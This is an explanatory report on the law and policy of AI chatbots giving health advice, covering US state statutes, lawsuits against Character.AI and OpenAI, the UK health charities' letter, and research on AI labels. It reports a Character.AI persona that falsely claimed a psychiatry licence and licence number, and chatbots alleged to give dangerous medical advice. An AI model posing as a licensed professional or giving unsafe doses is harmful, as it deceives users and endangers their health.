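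Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but generally not a government's action to enforce its regulatory laws, so Pennsylvania can probably continue its case. Winning might achieve little, however, because Character Technologies asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). An order against Character Technologies might not bind the new owner, Smirks and Pangs. The new owner would still have to obey the Medical Practice Act, but the state might need to sue again.

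Pennsylvania's attorney general was one of 40 who filed a notice in the bankruptcy on 14 October, asking for protections for users in any sale. They worried that the company's safety measures for children were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The buyer says it will maintain the company's safety standards. It is due to receive adult users' chat histories along with the platform. If these include the chats of people who talked to Emilie, the buyer could still tell those people that no psychiatrist was involved, although nobody has yet required it to.

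### California's AB 3030 and the message from the clinic

California has gone further than Pennsylvania in writing rules specifically for AI in health care. AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to generate messages to patients about their health. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

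The notice is a provenance label, but it comes with instructions that are more practical than most labels. They tell someone who doubts an AI-written message about a dose whom to call. Many users of a free chatbot, unlike a clinic's patients, have nobody to call.

In California, a clinic can leave the AI notice off a message if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed it. Suppose a clinic's software drafts a reply that says "two paracetamol tablets every four hours" but omits the daily limit. A nurse who notices the omission will add the limit, but one who approves forty drafts before lunch may miss it and send the patient a dangerous message with no label. The EU's exemption for reviewed articles has the same weakness, although California at least requires the reviewer to have a professional licence.

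There is evidence that clinicians miss such errors. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to simulated patient messages and planted errors in four of the drafts. Most of the doctors missed each error, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. Doctors might take more care with real patients, but they would also have less time.

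AB 3030 does not apply when someone uses ChatGPT at home, because OpenAI is not a clinic. The law therefore covers patients who already have a professional responsible for them, but not people who use a chatbot on their own.

### AB 489, SB 1146 and the doctor who does not exist

California's AB 489, which took effect on 1 January 2026, addresses the problem with Emilie more directly. The state already banned people from using titles such as "M.D." without a licence. The new law applies those bans to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It also prohibits any term, letter or phrase in an AI product or its advertising that implies that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the state's licensing boards enforce the law.

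AB 489 has an advantage over Pennsylvania's statute because it expressly makes the developer answerable for the words its system uses. Pennsylvania has to persuade a court that a company practised medicine through a character that one of its users invented. However, AB 489 refers only to words, so a silent avatar in a white coat and stethoscope might get around it. It also doesn't cover a chatbot that recommends the wrong insulin dose without claiming to be a doctor.

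Neither AB 3030 nor AB 489 covers an advertisement in which an AI-generated doctor praises a supplement. AB 3030 applies to health providers' messages to patients, and AB 489 applies to AI products and how their makers promote them. SB 1146, a California bill from 2026, deals directly with AI-generated health advertising.

### Bans on AI therapy, and notices elsewhere

Some states have banned the use of chatbots for therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois passed its law in August 2025. It allows licensed therapists to use AI for paperwork but prohibits anyone from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000.

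A ban on AI therapy is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, since a company can say that its product offers conversation, not treatment. Somebody who tells ChatGPT about a divorce every night may be getting something very like therapy from a product that isn't marketed as such. These bans will probably remove apps advertised as therapists and have much less effect on the chatbots most people use.

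Other states require notices. Texas health providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment, and Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Pennsylvania's Senate passed a bill in March 2026 that would make chatbots frequently remind users that they are not talking to a person, but White reports that a House committee had not voted on it by June. Under the bill, a user in Emilie's position would have seen a reminder and a false licence number in the same conversation, much as Character.AI's users already do.

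### Suits against OpenAI over medical advice

A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in a California state court, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

These are allegations, and the plaintiff could not prove them with a conversation log alone. A court would want to know what symptoms he described, whether a reasonable developer would have prevented the answer, and whether he would have gone to hospital if ChatGPT had told him to. The last point is often the hardest to prove, because people also put off seeing doctors when they haven't consulted a chatbot.

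Still, a lawsuit like this gets around the privacy of chatbot conversations, because an injured user can produce the whole conversation and a court can order the company to hand over its test results. A successful plaintiff would also get compensation for the injury, which a label, a correction notice or an FTC refund could not provide.

Another suit filed against OpenAI in 2026 seeks a court order making ChatGPT refuse questions about medication. Such an order would prevent some injuries and probably cause others. Someone who has already taken six paracetamol tablets and asks at two in the morning whether two more are safe needs to know that the limit is eight in 24 hours, and a refusal would leave them to guess. Refusals would do the most harm to people who have no doctor to ask. A narrower order would be better, such as one requiring OpenAI to test ChatGPT's answers about the drugs most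 often involved in poisonings and fix the failures by a set date.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints include that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. This answers the claims about children better than those about medicine, since most people who ask about drug doses are adults.

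The attorneys general have chosen a promising legal theory. If OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe, the states need to show only that this claim was misleading. They can use evidence from many conversations without proving that any one answer caused an injury. Like the FTC's rules on health advertising, the theory works less well against a company that makes no promises, and OpenAI already tells users in its terms of use not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

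Such warnings helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. A frightened patient is less likely than a journalist to check, so the ruling may not carry over to medical advice. But it gives developers a reason to keep general disclaimers on the screen, whether or not the disclaimers help users.

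### A mushroom guide and an aeronautical chart

Before chatbots, people who followed wrong advice in a book usually could not recover damages from its publisher. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became severely ill and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. It contrasted the book with an aeronautical chart, which courts had treated as a product because pilots use it more like a compass than a text.

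A chatbot's answers are words, like the contents of the mushroom guide, but people use them to work out a dose or decide whether to call an ambulance, much as a pilot uses a chart. Unlike Putnam, which neither wrote nor edited the book, OpenAI built and tested the system that composed the answer.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed and rejected the company's First Amendment defence for the time being (The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025)). The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed.

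That distinction is hard to apply to medical advice. If a chatbot leaves out the daily limit for paracetamol, the omission could be a flaw in how the developer trained and tested the model, or a wrong idea like the mushroom guide's. Plaintiffs will argue that it is a flaw in the model, and developers will argue that it is an idea. The parties in *Garcia* settled before a higher court could decide who was right.

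### Section 230 and a company's own model

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents a website from being "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. People injured by false medical posts on Facebook therefore could not normally sue Facebook for publishing them. The protection also applies to state law, so it could defeat a state's lawsuit.

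Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helped to create. The statute's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. On a plain reading, a developer whose model writes a sentence about paracetamol is at least partly responsible for it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this in 2023 at oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, when he said that AI-generated text goes beyond picking and choosing other people's content. The Supreme Court decided the case without settling the question.

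The opposing argument is that a model only rearranges what it learned from other people's writing, in response to a user's prompt. That seems weak for an answer like Emilie's, because no website in the training data listed that licence number for this character. The argument is stronger when a chatbot looks up a page and quotes it word for word, because it is then acting like a search engine and repeating someone else's words. For a summary, the argument's strength falls between these two cases, and the protection should be weaker the more the model changes. If Google's AI summary had copied a clinic's bad advice about pancreatic cancer, Google would have had a better claim to immunity than if the model had introduced the mistake.

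Section 230 could apply differently to different statements in Pennsylvania's case. A user seems to have written Emilie's description, "Doctor of psychiatry", so Character Technologies could argue that Section 230 protects it from liability for that phrase. The model generated the claim to be licensed in Pennsylvania and the false license number, so the state would do better to rely on those.

As a slightly perverse result, a developer might be safer from lawsuits if its chatbot reproduced a bad website exactly than if it introduced an error while improving the text. Courts could reduce this problem by asking who introduced the dangerous part, which has some precedent. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), an appeals court held that a website loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful.

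### When a state can make a chatbot carry a warning

A government-required warning on a chatbot's answers would be compelled speech, which the First Amendment limits. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could discipline him for the omission. Under this test, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

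The omission in Zauderer's advertisement was much like the one in the paracetamol advice. His statement about fees was true but incomplete, and a reader who acted on it could still have received an unexpected bill.

The Court was much stricter in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a challenge by centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion. California required licensed centres to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held by five votes to four that this was probably unconstitutional, because the notice was not about the centres' own services and abortion was a controversial subject.

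A second part of *NIFLA* matters more for chatbots. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they had no medical licence. Although this was a true statement about the centres themselves, the Court rejected the requirement. California had not shown that women were actually being misled, and the centres had to print 29 words in as many as 13 languages, even on a billboard that said only "Choose Life". Justice Clarence Thomas added that the Court was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", but chatbot warnings are too new to fit that description.

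A state that wants a notice to survive a court challenge should therefore keep it short and collect evidence that people are being misled. Pennsylvania's investigation would help provide that evidence. The table applies both rulings to four statements a state might require.

| Required statement | Is it about the developer's own service? | Is it factual and uncontroversial? | Prospects in court |
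|---|---|---|---|
| "You are talking to an AI" | Yes | Yes | Good, if brief |
| "No doctor has checked this answer" | Yes | Yes, where it is true | Good, with evidence that users assume otherwise |
| "Do not take more than eight tablets in 24 hours" | Partly, since it completes the chatbot's own advice | Yes | Fair |
| "Vaccines do not cause autism" | No | True, but a court may call it controversial | Poor |

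The statements that would tell users the most about the medical facts are the hardest to defend in court, because the legal test favours disclosures about a product over disclosures about the world. American states will therefore probably keep passing provenance rules, which courts are likely to uphold, even though those rules do little to stop chatbots from giving wrong doses. After the Supreme Court's March 2026 ruling in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a state can hardly avoid this legal problem by calling the advice professional conduct.

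All of this assumes that a chatbot's answers are speech. In *Garcia* the judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that they were. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises her analysis as cursory. The criticism has some force, since users have their own right to receive information and she explained little about why words from a model should count for less. But a ruling that the answers are speech would not make developers immune. The law professor Mary Anne Franks points out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that some speech has no constitutional protection. A false claim to hold a medical licence is probably easy to punish either way, because it closely resembles ordinary fraud.

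### The FTC's proposal on altered outputs

The federal government has meanwhile sought to limit state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy under which a company that alters its AI's outputs to comply with state law may be deceiving its users.

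The FTC's theory could protect accurate medical information. If a state required chatbots to answer that infant vaccines may cause autism, in line with the CDC's revised page, a developer that obeyed would knowingly give users a misleading answer. Those users could not tell that a legislature had dictated it.

It would be much harder to apply to the health laws that states have passed. AB 489 bars chatbots from implying that they are licensed, and a false claim to a licence is not a truthful output. AB 3030 adds a true notice to a message and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. Labelling an AI-generated reply as "AI-generated" neither alters the reply nor deceives the user.

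Rules about content are more open to challenge. A law that made chatbots refuse medication questions would suppress true answers along with false ones, and a developer could call that an alteration. A law that made chatbots state the daily limit whenever they give a paracetamol dose would also change the output. But the FTC's guidance on advertising treats omitting such a fact as deceptive, so the agency would have to argue that a chatbot misleads people by stating a fact that a packet of tablets must include.

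The theory also makes the FTC a judge of which medical answers are truthful. The agency already judges advertisers' health claims, but it has much less experience with contested advice that isn't used to sell anything, and its view could change with its leadership.

An FTC policy statement tells companies how the agency intends to use its powers, but it does not have the force of law. A court would decide for itself whether federal law overrides a particular state statute. A developer could still cite the policy when a state sued it, and a small state might drop a sensible rule on drug doses to avoid the expense of litigation.

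## Proposals for warnings and verified sources in AI health answers

Two proposals from 2026 would go beyond the notices that the EU and some American states require. In May, four researchers at American universities argued that nobody can regulate chatbots' medical harm while only the companies can see it. On 2 November, 115 British health organisations asked their government for compulsory warnings on AI health information and priority for verified sources. In experiments, many readers did not notice an AI label, and a label that did affect readers lowered their trust in sound advice. Better records and reporting therefore look more useful than another general warning.

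### The letter from 115 health organisations

The Patient Information Forum (PIF), the non-profit behind the PIF TICK quality mark, organised the letter with Marie Curie, Macmillan Cancer Support, Cancer Research UK and the British Heart Foundation. They addressed it to Kanishka Narayan, the UK's new minister for AI. According to the Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*, the signatories want the government to bring together AI companies, the health system, regulators and patient groups to agree minimum safety standards. They also want it to monitor how AI health information affects patient safety, public health and health inequalities. The letter makes five more specific requests:

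- a recognised way to verify UK sources of health information, building on marks such as the PIF TICK
- AI systems that give priority to verified NHS and accredited UK sources, and cite them
- guidance on high-risk topics where chatbots should direct users to trusted information and support
- compulsory transparency, including warnings that health information is AI-generated and may be inaccurate
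- links to NHS services, health professionals and specialist support organisations.

The proposed warning would be both a provenance label and a disclaimer. Any AI answer may be inaccurate, so the warning would probably appear under every answer, like the notice on supplements. The guidance on high-risk topics could achieve more. If it covered overdoses, for example, a chatbot that gave a paracetamol dose would also have to link to the NHS page with the daily limit.

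One reason for requesting UK sources is that AI answers often rely on American ones that may be irrelevant in the UK, according to Sophie Randall, PIF's director. American advice can also be dangerous there. For example, the label on regular-strength Tylenol allows ten tablets in 24 hours, but each contains only 325 mg of paracetamol. Someone who took ten British tablets of 500 mg would exceed the NHS limit of eight.

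### What PIF's members had seen

The Patient Information Forum (PIF) surveyed its members between August and October 2025, and 62 organisations replied. Nearly half had seen inaccuracies about their subject in AI search summaries (*Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews*). Nearly one in ten, or about six organisations, had evidence that such misinformation had affected the people they serve.

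The survey shows that specialists keep finding mistakes, but not how common they are. A charity that saw one bad summary counts the same as one that saw fifty, and members with a complaint were probably more likely to reply. The campaign's other figures have similar limits. Liver UK (2026), one of the signatories, notes that six in ten UK clinicians say they have had to correct AI-generated misinformation, a figure that would include a doctor who did so once. TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) reports that physicians blame social media more than chatbots for the increase in medical misinformation.

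More than six in ten of the organisations had also lost website visits since AI summaries appeared, most often between 11% and 25%. One in ten said this was affecting their income. The signatories therefore have a financial interest in AI systems citing them, and PIF would benefit if the government adopted its quality mark. This doesn't discredit the request, because chatbots depend on somebody writing accurate pages about rare cancers, and charities may write fewer of them if nobody visits.

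### Google's response and the government's silence

The campaigners went to Google first, presenting a report on AI search results in July 2025, according to the Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*. They asked the company to prioritise verified UK sources and to warn users explicitly that summaries might be inaccurate. The coalition says in The Pharma Letter's *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework* that Google removed dangerous content only after the Guardian's investigation in January 2026, which used the coalition's evidence.

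The government does not seem to have replied publicly to the letter by early December 2026. A month before the letter, it had accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) will consult in 2027 on which AI products count as medical devices and how to classify them. This could bring some health chatbots under regulation, though perhaps not general-purpose ones.

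The MHRA has already advised that chatbots should not replace health professionals, as Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media* (2025) reports. That advice puts the responsibility on patients, some of whom use a chatbot because they cannot get an appointment.

### Making the harm visible

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) begins with a man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide. His doctors learned only after days of treatment that he had used ChatGPT, and they never saw the conversation.

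Harm from a chatbot's medical advice can be hard to detect because only the user and the company can see the conversation, and the user may not realise that anything went wrong. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a lump, they may not connect a late diagnosis with that conversation months earlier. Other sources of medical harm leave records, such as a doctor's notes, reports of a drug's side effects, or a misleading advertisement that a regulator can read.

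DeVerna and colleagues put transparency first. They want a right for users to get copies of their own health conversations, a reporting system like the one for drug side effects, and continuing access for independent researchers. AI companies would also have to disclose dangerous exchanges they discover themselves.

The reporting system is the most promising of these ideas. Suppose a patient arrives at hospital with liver damage after taking twelve paracetamol tablets a day. A nurse asks where the dose came from, the patient opens the AI conversation, and the hospital sends a copy to a national database. One report proves little, but if several hospitals report answers that omit the daily limit, officials can ask the developer how often its model leaves it out.

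Reports alone would not give an error rate, because many injuries would go unreported and nobody outside the company would know how many users had received safe answers. Giving researchers access to users' conversations could fill that gap. The EU already requires the largest online platforms to give researchers access to data, but DeVerna and colleagues say that compliance has fallen well short. Access would also raise privacy concerns, because the conversations contain diagnoses and other intimate details. A developer could reduce the risk by running researchers' searches itself and releasing only the totals, but someone would have to check that it ran them honestly.

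The right to copies would probably make the most difference in the United States, because British and EU data protection law already lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds on them. Many chatbots also keep a history that users can open.

Some of the paper's other proposals are less convincing. It recommends that social media platforms not distribute AI-generated health content widely until experts have vetted it, but acknowledges that nobody could check the millions of versions AI can produce. It also credits the EU's AI Act with making platforms label deepfakes, but that duty falls on whoever uses the AI tool professionally.

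The paper also calls for malpractice liability for chatbots that give medical guidance, and for an end to any Section 230 immunity for harmful AI health content. It cites a preliminary ruling from May 2026 in which a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims its AI summaries had made about certain publishers. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and did not accept that advising users to verify them relieved Google of responsibility. The case concerned reputations, not health, but the ruling contrasts with the American defamation case in which ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI win. If other courts followed Munich, developers would have less legal reason to rely on a general disclaimer and more reason to fix the answers.

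### Whether an AI label lowers trust in medical advice

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people identical replies to questions about giving up smoking, colonoscopies, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They told one group that a doctor had written the replies, another that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor had worked with AI. In the first experiment, with 1,050 people, the AI label lowered reliability ratings by 0.28 standard deviations compared with the doctor label. In the second, with 1,230 people in the UK, the AI label also made participants less willing to follow the advice. Mentioning a doctor alongside the AI did not remove the effect.

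A doctor had checked every reply for accuracy, so participants who trusted the "AI" version less were discounting sound advice.

Doctors who disclose their use of AI may lose trust too. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the description mentioned AI, even for administrative work. They were less willing to make an appointment, too. This gives clinics in California a reason to have a professional review each AI-written message, since reviewed messages don't need the notice.

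*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested 1,502 Americans. Participants rated advice at 3.53 out of 5 for credibility if they thought it came from a nurse, 3.21 if from ChatGPT and 3.13 if from an "AI nurse". Intuitiveness made a similar difference, with intuitive advice scoring 3.46 and accurate but counterintuitive advice 3.12. That gap was wider for chest pain than for diet. This is worrying for the faulty paracetamol advice, because "two tablets every four hours" sounds sensible.

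Both studies compared AI with a health professional. A labelling law would mostly add a notice to text that otherwise names no author, and two other experiments tested a situation closer to that. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a short ChatGPT text about diets, supplements or snacks in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*. About half saw a note underneath saying that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. The note had no significant effect on how much readers trusted the text or intended to act on it.

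Only 41.5% of the people who saw the note could later identify AI as the source. This group tended to have more education and to know more about nutrition. Readers with less knowledge to help them spot a mistake were therefore the most likely to miss the note.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found that labels had no effect even when people noticed them. In the study, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments for policies such as paying student athletes. The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The average difference between readers who saw an AI label and those who saw no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although more than nine in ten people who were told who the author was believed it. The study tested political messages, not health information, and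 its label described the AI as an expert rather than warning readers.

These results suggest that a brief "AI-generated" note under a chatbot's answer would change very little. Chatbot users, unlike the people in these experiments, already know they are talking to AI. A stronger warning might have more effect, but unless it depended on the answer's accuracy, it would also discourage people from following good advice.

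### Trust in wrong answers and unmarked ones

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 people to judge medical answers from doctors and from AI. Participants found the AI answers that physicians had judged inaccurate about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and tended to say they would follow the inaccurate advice.

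Confidence in AI may make this worse. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study of 594 people in which those who thought AI was good at diagnosis were less inclined to try to identify AI-generated misinformation.

An accuracy warning on some AI health answers would give readers a reason to check those answers, but it could also make them trust answers without a warning more. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found this increase in trust with political news in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In one experiment with 1,568 people, participants were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines when none carried a warning. When some false headlines carried warnings, participants were willing to share 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without warnings. They apparently took the lack of a warning as a sign that a headline was true.

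The researchers also tried marking some true headlines as verified. Willingness to share the unmarked false headlines then fell to 26.9%, presumably because readers could see that unmarked headlines had not been checked. A chatbot that marks some answers as doubtful should therefore also show which of its other answers are verified and which are unchecked.

### An automatic accuracy label on 1,000 answers

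Suppose a developer builds software that checks health answers and adds the warning "This answer may be wrong" when it finds a problem. Suppose also that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the software catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the correct answers.

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 | 29.6% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% |
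| All answers | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

Of the 135 people who see a flag, 95 have a correct answer but will probably conclude, like the rest, that it is wrong. A flag is a good reason to check an answer but not to reject it. People who check will usually find that the answer was right, so they will learn to ignore later flags.

The other 865 will probably conclude that their answer is safe, and 855 of them will be right. The remaining ten have a wrong answer and may trust it more than they would have without the checker.

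Whether the flags reduce harm depends on how people respond to both flagged and unflagged answers. Suppose that without flags, 60% of people would follow an answer without checking it, so 30 people would follow a wrong one. With flags, perhaps 30% of people who got a flagged answer would follow it unchecked, as would 80% of those who got an unflagged one. Then 12 people would follow a flagged wrong answer and eight would follow an unflagged wrong answer, 20 in total. But if people got used to the flags and 60% followed flagged answers again, the total would rise to 32, slightly more than the 30 without flags.

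Better models would make the flags less reliable. If only five answers in 1,000 were wrong, the same checker would catch four of them and flag about 100 correct answers, so about one flag in 26 would indicate a mistake. To keep the flags as reliable as before, the developer would have to cut the share of correct answers that are flagged from 10% to about 1%.

The checker's misses would also follow patterns. Software that compares each statement with medical guidance could pass the faulty paracetamol advice, because its only fault is an omission. If the checker is another language model, it may also have the same gaps in knowledge as the first.

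The developer could have the model rewrite the 135 flagged answers using a trusted page, check them again, and warn users only about those it still could not confirm. This would often be better than showing the original answers with a warning.

### Labelling the answer, the source or the model

The PIF letter focuses on sources and a general warning. A regulator could also require a label on each answer or published test results for the whole model. The table compares these options using made-up labels.

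| What the label describes | Example | What the user can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | "This dose leaves out the daily limit" | Correct the mistake | False alarms and missed errors |
| The source | "Based on an NHS page" | Open the page and compare | The model may misread the page, or the page may be wrong |
| The model | "Gave safe dosing advice in 97% of tests" | Choose a safer chatbot | It does not show which answers are wrong |

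A label on the answer is the hardest to produce but, if it is right, the most useful, because it tells the user what to change. A developer could probably write reliable warnings in advance for a short list of well-understood dangers, such as common overdoses. Warnings about everything else would depend on a checker like the one in the example.

Source labels are cheaper because an assessor can approve a publisher once and many chatbots can use the result. But a verified source may have used AI. The Patient Information Forum's (PIF's) *Balancing the risks and benefits of AI* lists translation and plain-language summaries among the uses that health information producers are considering, so a charity's leaflet could be both verified and AI-generated. If the government adopted both of PIF's ideas without an exception for reviewed text, the leaflet might carry both a mark encouraging readers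 to trust it and a warning discouraging them from doing so.

Model labels would mostly help regulators, journalists and people choosing a chatbot. They could also put pressure on developers, who would not want to publish a worse score than a competitor's. But the choice of test matters a great deal, because in the Oxford study the models did far better alone than people did when using them. A developer would prefer to publish the scores the models get alone, so an independent body should choose the tests, which should include real users.

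Researchers have begun testing this kind of label with patients. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, 340 Americans compared simulated labels that varied eight kinds of information about an AI device for heart patients. Chatbot labels would need similar tests, because a score of 97% could easily reassure someone whose question is among the 3% the chatbot gets wrong.

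### Cost, warning fatigue and official views

Having clinicians review every doubtful answer would be too expensive. If each of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users asked one question a week, the checker in the example would flag about 31 million answers. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 65,000 full-time clinicians. Clinicians could realistically review the sources, the test questions and a sample of answers, but even that needs reliable funding, which the HON website seal did not have.

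Warning fatigue is a strong objection to the compulsory warning in the PIF letter. Most readers in the study by König and colleagues missed the AI note the first time it appeared, so they are unlikely to pay more attention to it after many repetitions. A warning that appears only for high-risk topics would be easier to notice, and PIF's request for guidance on those topics would be a good starting point.

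The third objection is that a preference for verified sources favours official views. DeVerna and colleagues go furthest and want chatbots to answer health questions only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. This rule would have excluded the CDC's revised page on vaccines and autism if the societies had rejected it. But it could leave someone with a rare disease without an answer, because the most detailed information may come from a patient group that no society has assessed. PIF asks AI systems to prioritise verified sources, which would still let them use others.

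BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) defends the variety of an ordinary search page, where patients could compare hospitals, forums and news sites. It also shows what can go wrong without a standard. Google's AI summary mixed legitimate advice with detailed instructions for cleaning teeth by "oil pulling" with coconut oil, a practice that dental science does not support.

A chatbot could follow verified sources and still tell users when respected bodies disagree. For example, the NHS routinely invites women for breast screening from the age of 50, while the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends it from 40. A 45-year-old woman in Leeds first needs to know what the NHS will offer her, but a chatbot limited to British sources might never tell her that the US task force recommends screening at her age.
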